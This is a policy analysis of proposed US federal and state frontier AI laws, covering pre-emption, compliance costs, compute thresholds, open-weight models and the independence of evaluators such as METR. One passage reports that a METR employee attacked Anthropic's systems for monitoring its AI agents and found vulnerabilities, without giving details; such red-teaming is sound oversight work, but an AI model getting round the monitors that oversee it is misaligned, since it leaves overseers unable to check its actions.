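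They could not directly fine a company for refusing the evaluator's advice, although Commerce could write a minimum requirement that covered the problem. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to act early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The text may give the secretary more discretion than Fathom assumes. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the deaths would be far off, so the secretary could suspend the model in the example immediately. A company would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

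FRONTIER also has weaknesses. Evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could be allowed to remain quite dangerous if it were useful enough. Without Congress, Commerce could exempt companies by raising the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but it could not lower them to cover more companies. A company seeking corrosive capture would therefore have reason to lobby for higher thresholds after the bill had passed.

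The Senate proposal seems best suited to risks that are not imminent. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send in auditors without waiting for an emergency. The precautions requirement resembles the "reasonable care" in the last version of SB 1047 and has the same weakness, since nobody has said what "reasonable" would mean.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators were negotiating in private and that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text. Outsiders could not see what anyone had asked for. According to Newsquawk, Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, reported that the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. If this is true, one company had remarkable influence over a law that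 would bind it. But it is unclear from the report whether Anthropic wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one, which would determine whether its objection counted as corrosive capture.

### Pre-emption as the price of a federal law

All three proposals would override state laws, which suggests that Congress won't pass a federal law without pre-emption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. Their first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Trahan had already faced considerable opposition over this.

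FRONTIER's preemption of state law is narrower but has no expiry date. States could not write stricter laws on disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315 as the targets. In return, state attorneys general could receive companies' reports and sue companies that break the federal rules, even if the federal administration chose not to enforce them.

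Anthropic said in its June framework that Congress should not pre-empt state law without a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Alex Bores, the sponsor of RAISE, quoted this condition and thought the October draft closely matched the framework overall but fell short of it in places. He also thought the draft was weaker than existing state laws on reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. The list of risks supports his view that the draft fell short of the framework, because in June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models over four dangers, including automated AI research. The draft deals with automated research elsewhere but does not make it a ground for blocking a model. By Anthropic's own condition, the draft should not have included pre-emption.

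How much the states would give up also depends on what laws they might pass next. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent. thezvi thought Anthropic was offering to give up state laws at the worst time, just before an election in which Republicans were likely to lose the House. Supporters of strict rules could expect a better deal from the next Congress. But Trump would still be president, and Reuters interpreted his September remarks as an indication that he would not sign new AI rules. Waiting would at least keep the state laws in place, but it might not produce a federal law before 2029.

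Pre-emption could be worth more to companies than any concession on testing. They already publish frameworks and pay for some outside evaluation, so the draft's duties would change little at Anthropic. Barring stricter state laws would protect it from duties that legislators have not yet thought of. Since the draft gives Commerce no power to set standards, only another act of Congress could add such duties.

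### From the draft to the November principles

None of the three proposals had become law by late autumn. The House received FRONTIER on 23 July and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and some provisions also went to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 11 September, participants in the Senate talks disagreed over how far to go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). On 5 November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. On 30 November Amodei was asking Congress to pass a law based on his five principles.

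Those principles go well beyond the October draft. They include the licensing and rulemaking that the draft left out and drop most of its pre-emption. They also let an agency act without an imminent danger, so in the virus example it could keep the model off the market until the company had better filters.

Anthropic moved in about six weeks from a draft weaker than FRONTIER to a proposal stronger than it. Cimino's reply in October supports Anthropic's claim that it was already working on some of these ideas. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic trying a mild version in private and asking for more after critics published it. Both explanations may be partly right. The criticism came largely from people who share Anthropic's fears about AI, including some it might want to hire, so they would be harder for the company to ignore than Sacks.

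## Who bears the cost of compliance

Safety rules protect large AI companies from competition only if they burden competitors more heavily. A rough measure is

burden = annual fixed cost of compliance ÷ annual revenue.

As an illustration, suppose a law costs every company it covers $10 million a year, enough to employ 20 specialists at $500,000 each.

| Annual revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden if the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million |
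|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02 percent | 0.02 percent |
| $500 million | 2 percent | None, rising to 2 percent once revenue passes the line |
| $5 million | 200 percent | None |

Without an exemption, compliance would cost the smallest company twice its revenue. The exemption keeps the cost to 2 percent of revenue or less for every company. But a company just above the exemption threshold still pays a hundred times the share of revenue that the $50 billion company pays, so the exemption protects start-ups much better than it protects mid-sized challengers.

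Revenue is a poor measure of the compliance burden on AI developers that rely on investors' money. If the burden is calculated as compliance costs divided by revenue, it is infinite for a company with no sales. Yet if that company spends $1.2 billion a year on research, $10 million in compliance costs adds less than 1 percent to its budget.

The formula also includes the whole cost of compliance, but only the cost the law adds affects competition. Anthropic says it already followed the practices in SB 53. If it was already spending $9 million of the $10 million, the law would cost it $1 million and a newcomer the full $10 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have the same advantage, since they also had safety frameworks before the law.

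California's exemption is only partial. A developer that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million does not have to publish a safety framework, but it must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those duties are cheap compared with training the model.

### Estimates of the real cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a frontier developer each year. Fiscal analyses in California's legislature estimate a bill's cost to the state rather than to developers.

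When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. High-risk systems include software that helps decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. The supporting study also estimated a fixed cost for suppliers with no quality-management system, who would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a supplier with revenue of €5 million, the yearly cost alone would be 1.4 percent of revenue.

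None of these figures applies to frontier developers. The Commission's proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament and national governments added those duties later. The figures do suggest that the rules on high-risk uses, which have no compute threshold, are a bigger threat to small European companies than the duties for general-purpose models.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a similar point about the United States, using the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A bill like that reaches far more companies than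 a frontier safety law does.

The only available price for a large evaluation contract comes from The American Conservative, which says in an attack on Amodei's plans that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If the figure is right, $200 million a year would be 0.4 percent of revenue for the $50 billion company in the table and 40 percent for the $500 million company. No law in force requires anything so expensive, and a smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators. But Amodei's November principles would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, so the entry-barrier argument is stronger against Anthropic's current proposals than against the state laws it supported in 2025.

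Delay can cost more than the evaluator's fee. A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year spends $300 million during a three-month wait for an evaluator, though not all of that money is wasted. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The House FRONTIER Act would limit the risk by requiring licensed evaluators only for developers it defines as "very large". It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check every year whether there are enough evaluators and whether new ones can enter the market.

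Legislators could remove much of the disadvantage by changing who pays. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests funding evaluators through the government or a common pool financed by the industry. If companies paid into the pool in proportion to revenue, a 0.02 percent levy would cost the $50 billion company $10 million and the $500 million company $100,000. The framework presents pooled funding as a way to keep evaluators independent and does not specify how to divide the bill.

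### Where the threshold sits

The dispute over who has to comply is largely about a factor of ten in training computation.

| Rule or proposal | Training computation | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | None reported |
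| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as reported | Unclear |

A compute threshold works as a spending threshold that falls every year as computation gets cheaper. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at a rent of $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost $140 million. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, but they show that a well-funded start-up could already reach 10²⁵. If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost of reaching 10²⁶ would fall to $14 million in less than seven years.

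Developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so any list of covered companies is an estimate. SB 53 and RAISE almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and perhaps Microsoft and Amazon. This is consistent with Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of five to ten American companies at the frontier. The EU's lower computation threshold probably adds the French developer Mistral. The financial tests in Anthropic's framework would make its list more similar to SB 53's.

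*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above each compute threshold will grow quickly, with between 103 and 306 exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and between 45 and 148 exceeding 10²⁶. It also considers a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would add about 14 to 16 models a year.

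Strong competitors can also fall below a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Anyone who wanted to use a compute threshold against DeepSeek would have had to set it much lower.

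David Sacks objected to the 10²⁵-FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft on 17 October, the day after the draft became public. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objected again on 30 November, arguing that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is about 100 times too low to single out frontier models.

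Sacks is right about the trend, and right that 10²⁵ no longer describes the frontier. His warning about start-ups is accurate if the draft bill dropped the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework. Baker Botts gives those tests for the framework but not for the bill, so it is unclear whether the draft kept them. If it did, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however large a model it trained.

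In an essay of 30 November, quoted by Hot Air, Amodei replied to such complaints that Anthropic's rules fall "entirely or disproportionately" on frontier companies. The word "disproportionately" allows for some burden on others. Anthony Cimino did not include the compute threshold among the four main criticisms he listed in his October reply, which thezvi reproduces. Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing the clause that defines a covered developer.

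Anthropic's earlier proposals support Amodei, because the company has since raised its suggested revenue threshold, and a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have lowered it. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave example thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and invited start-ups to comment. Its 2026 framework raises the revenue figure to $500 million. A company earning $200 million a year and spending less than $1 billion on research would have fallen under the first set of rules but not the second.

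The criteria for which companies a rule covers also need regular updating. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review them at least once a year. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to submit models for federal testing before release. Under that bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress did nothing, the bill would cover more and more companies.

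### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute threshold and regulate large companies directly. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products change too quickly for officials to approve one at a time. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office.

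They mainly complain that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by spending more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, but it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Developers can also run dozens of small models together as one system.

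The computation used to train a model is hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data, a run that crashed and restarted, or an experiment that didn't improve the model. If states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

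Research spending is easier to observe and changes more slowly. If a law covered only companies that spend at least $1 billion on research, the illustrative $10 million compliance cost would be at most 1 percent of a covered company's research budget. Such a law could hardly be a barrier to a start-up. It would also let officials examine risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging security systems or a foreign government stealing a training method.

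The proposal's weakness is that a cheap model can be dangerous too. It would not cover a company that spent $300 million and found a much more efficient training method, or one that copied a leading model's abilities into a smaller model at low cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of which research counts is also loose. It depends on whether a developer aims at abilities comparable to or beyond "typical human cognition", and lawyers could dispute the meaning of that phrase for years.

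Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches, so a developer that spent $2 billion on many small models would be exempt from Anthropic's rules but not from Ball and Ramakrishnan's. Amodei mentioned only "a threshold of compute" in the essay he published alongside the framework, which may have led critics to overlook the financial tests.

### Duties that open-weight developers cannot meet

The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) argues that protecting model weights and requiring outside tests would together put pressure on open-weight releases, and criticises Amodei for never addressing this. It says a leading company can absorb the cost but an open-weight publisher mostly can't. That is true of a small publisher, but for Meta or the Chinese technology group Alibaba, the obstacle is what some of the duties require rather than the cost.

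| Duty | Whether an open-weight developer can meet it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Yes |
| Let an outside evaluator examine the model | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes, until it publishes them |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it hears about, since it cannot see how people use their copies |
| Keep safeguards in place after release | No |
| Restrict or withdraw a released model | No, because other people keep their copies |

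SB 53 avoids the worst of these conflicts. It asks large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, so a company can publish its weights without breaking a promise. The security section of Anthropic's framework is not limited to unreleased weights. The framework would also let a government agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which an open-weight developer could not do. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

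Even a neutral test can favour closed models. The test in Anthropic's framework is whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe after "taking active safeguards into account". A closed model that could help make a biological weapon might pass because its filters block such requests. An equally capable open-weight model should fail, because anyone can remove the filters. The different results reflect a real difference in danger, but they also mean that closed models could stay on the market at a level of ability that would keep open models off it.

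thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can avoid this. A bill cannot let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it, and also deal with catastrophic risks. He thinks critics who call the FRONTIER Act an attack on open models will say the same of any bill that meets the second aim. The first analysis he saw accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI, but called it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds. The regulator could only raise them, so that particular fear is misplaced.

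In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, close to Mozilla's later estimate. A lead that short gives Anthropic and OpenAI a commercial motive to seek a slowdown, because they can charge a premium for an ability only until a cheaper model has it too. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for a slowdown just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety".

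The same four-month gap also raises a safety concern. If a closed model can break into banks' computer systems in January, a model with similar skills and removable safeguards could be available to everyone by May, and the banks have until then to repair their systems. Four months is an average across many abilities, so a particular dangerous skill might arrive sooner or much later. But if the figure is roughly right, rules that bind only closed models delay the danger by months. A company that worried only about safety would therefore still want the rules to cover its open-weight competitors.

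Many of those competitors are Chinese, and neither California nor the federal government can easily audit a laboratory in Beijing. Hot Air, which regards Amodei's proposals as self-serving, also says they would bind only American companies. If so, Anthropic would accept a cost that some of its cheapest rivals escape, and the proposals would not protect it from those rivals unless Congress also kept non-compliant foreign models out of the American market.

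### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

Economists have measured how an earlier technology law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, affected competition. The regulation took effect in May 2018 and limits how organisations can collect and use personal data.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effects among advertising vendors,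 the group regulators watched most closely, persisted.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture-capital deals in the EU with those in the United States from July 2017 to September 2018, so that a worldwide change in investment would not distort the result. After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6 percent. The data covered only about four months under the new law. Some investors may have postponed deals or moved their money to the United States, which would make the law look more damaging than it was.

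Both studies support the general claim that a well-meant rule can favour large companies. They are weaker evidence about SB 53 because the data-protection law applies to companies of every size, apart from limited relief such as lighter record-keeping for organisations with fewer than 250 employees. Small advertising vendors had to comply or leave the market, whereas SB 53 requires little of small AI developers in California. The EU AI Act is more like the data-protection law because it has no revenue-based exemption for a start-up that trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

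Small developers could lose customers because of a rule even if they are exempt from it. The websites probably dropped small vendors partly because they feared being held responsible for a vendor's mistakes. A hospital might similarly prefer an AI supplier that had passed an official audit, even if the law did not require smaller suppliers to have one. This pressure should be weaker than it was in 2018, because SB 53 does not make customers liable for a developer's failures. Voluntary audits that small developers could afford would reduce it further.

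## Whether the testers are independent

A law that forbids the release of dangerous models can change very little if the developer controls the testing. Control depends on who selects the tester, who pays, how much the tester can see, who may publish the results and who sets the pass mark. A company that controls enough of these can get a favourable result without bribing or deceiving anyone.

Suppose a model is dangerous, but an honest evaluator has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. A company that hires one evaluator and must publish the result has a 20 percent chance of a clean report. If it can hire three and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. A duty to disclose every evaluation the company commissions would let readers see the other two reports.

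Payment can erode an evaluator's independence over time, because an evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to interpret ambiguous results in the company's favor. Dependence on access can have the same effect, because even an unpaid evaluator cannot do its work if the company stops giving it access.

| | Government institutes | Evaluators a company hires | METR's team inside Anthropic |
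|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester | The government, but the company decides whether to submit a model | The company | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The company | METR's donors |
| What the tester can see | Whatever the company agrees to provide | Whatever the contract allows | Nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Who may publish | The institute, usually within an agreement with the company | Often the evaluator only with the company's approval | METR, after any redactions by Anthropic |
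| Who sets the pass mark | No one outside the company | Usually the company | Anthropic, though METR can publicly disagree |

The two main government institutes are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. They do best on selection and payment, since a company cannot replace them with a friendlier institute or cut their budgets. But companies submit models voluntarily, so an institute that embarrassed a developer might not get early access to that developer's next model. Governments also have their own interests. Reports that CAISI's staff were answering informally to a White House office are worrying, regardless of whether the White House wants to help a company or punish it.

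### No agreed way to test

Andrew Strait, who recently left the British institute, told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times report that restaurants, banks and airlines have to meet common standards, but that no universal standards exist for testing the safety and security of AI systems. A restaurant inspector can compare a refrigerator's temperature with a number in a rulebook, but an AI evaluator has no such number for judging whether a model is safe enough, which makes it hard to tell a lenient evaluator from a careful one.

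Conrad Stosz, the former head of CAISI, said in the same report that it was "a little ambiguous" what companies meant by embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, which he chairs, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The standard can help readers judge an evaluator's independence, but it does not provide the missing number.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluators work for the tested company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

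He also objects that AEF-1 forbids the tested company from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control. A competitor's stake would also be more likely to make an evaluator too harsh than too lenient, which would threaten OpenAI more than the public.

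### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

METR's early work with AI companies was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said it had piloted some evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI but did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. That changed at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when the company started giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026).

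METR's team has six people. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

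Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

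Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Caution is reasonable because a detailed review could help someone make a weapon. But redactions could remove the dangerous details without giving the company a veto over the conclusions. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

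Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has hired the consultancy Accenture through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Accenture is too large to depend on one client. But in December 2025 the two companies announced an Accenture business that helps companies adopt Claude, so Accenture gains when customers trust Anthropic's models.

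The embedded METR team's output is still hard to judge. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but does not attribute either to the embedded team. On 5 November, METR also published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work behind that finding began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

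METR's other reviews show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that the risks from automated research were low. Part of the problem was a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Two months earlier, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

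METR agreed in November that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The public version of Anthropic's August report had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version expressed less certainty. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The numerical difference is tiny, but only an evaluator with access to both versions could have revealed how much doubt the company had left out.

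Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, while METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions relied on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

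McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to develop AI faster. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it doesn't justify letting Anthropic decide how much to hide. A government agency or a judge could settle disputes over redactions without publishing the evidence.

The team may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. More money may not solve this quickly. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling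 to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but the comparison omits the supervisors' legal authority. A bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Removing METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but the company is free to do it. Amodei's November proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would deal with this objection if the law also limited a company's power to dismiss them.

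### METR's links to Anthropic's investors and staff

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that David Sacks has questioned METR's independence, citing its ties to Anthropic employees and investors. Readers can check much of this against METR's own disclosures.

The most popular version of the charge involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In September the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. The post attracted nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but Protos did not verify the post's claims.

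The first part of the claim has good support. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8 percent of the company, which would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

The link to METR is much weaker. METR names many of its funders on its website, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares did not literally go to his organisation. But METR's list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from several donors, so an indirect contribution remains possible.

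Two other Anthropic investors have better-documented links to METR. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and former Google head Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR lists funding from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Tallinn. Sacks is therefore right that some of METR's money comes from people who have invested in Anthropic.

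The donations do not give METR a share of Anthropic's profits. Someone who worries about AI might invest in the company that seems most careful and fund an organisation to check it. But METR might hesitate to publish something that would cost a major donor a lot of money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. A similar rule for large shareholders would address more of the criticism.

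METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI companies' models, which it needs for its evaluations and research. This is normal when a company wants an outsider to test its product, but it makes METR dependent on the goodwill of the companies it assesses.

METR also employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR said some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It would be hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no connection to anyone who builds them.

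In the most troubling case, one person on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, as Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosures. METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question about whether anyone was working for both organisations. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings, but METR could have avoided the conflict by moving that person to other work.

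Sacks's charge does not cover another conflict. METR says it prototyped the approach on which many companies have built their safety policies, and it now assesses how well one of them, Anthropic, manages its risks. Accountants generally may not audit their own work, because people are slow to find fault with their own ideas. METR might readily notice if Anthropic applied its policy badly, but be slower to conclude that the whole approach was mistaken.

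Infobae reports no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated plan for regulatory capture. METR has also criticized Anthropic, which is evidence against Anthropic controlling it. The links between them are still good reasons not to make METR the only evaluator and not to let Anthropic alone decide whether METR remains an evaluator.

### Who would choose and pay the auditors

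The new laws do more to establish who may act as an auditor than to stop companies from hiring their own.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state attorney general to approve private organisations that would certify AI models. Developers could have chosen their certifier, and certification would have helped them defend against some lawsuits. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a certifier that lost its independence from the industry. That would have excluded the worst certifiers, but competition for customers would still have rewarded the most lenient of the rest.

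The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. Companies would still have hired and paid their auditors. Legislators amended both bills before they became law.

Illinois' SB 315 leaves its yearly audits to private auditors. Unless the state appoints and pays them, companies will do so.

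The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than Anthropic's draft federal bill because it is voluntary. A company can keep its pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator by choosing one it likes. The bill would have barred tying an evaluator's payment to the result, though it would still have let evaluators certify themselves.

Anthropic's suggestion of a common fund for evaluators would address how they are paid, but on its own it would still leave them dependent on companies to choose them.

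### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who selects and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial involving 473 plants, conducted with the state regulator.

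About half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The reforms made auditors about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pollution varied among them.

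AI companies usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. A reform like Gujarat's would have an agency assign evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of their tests.

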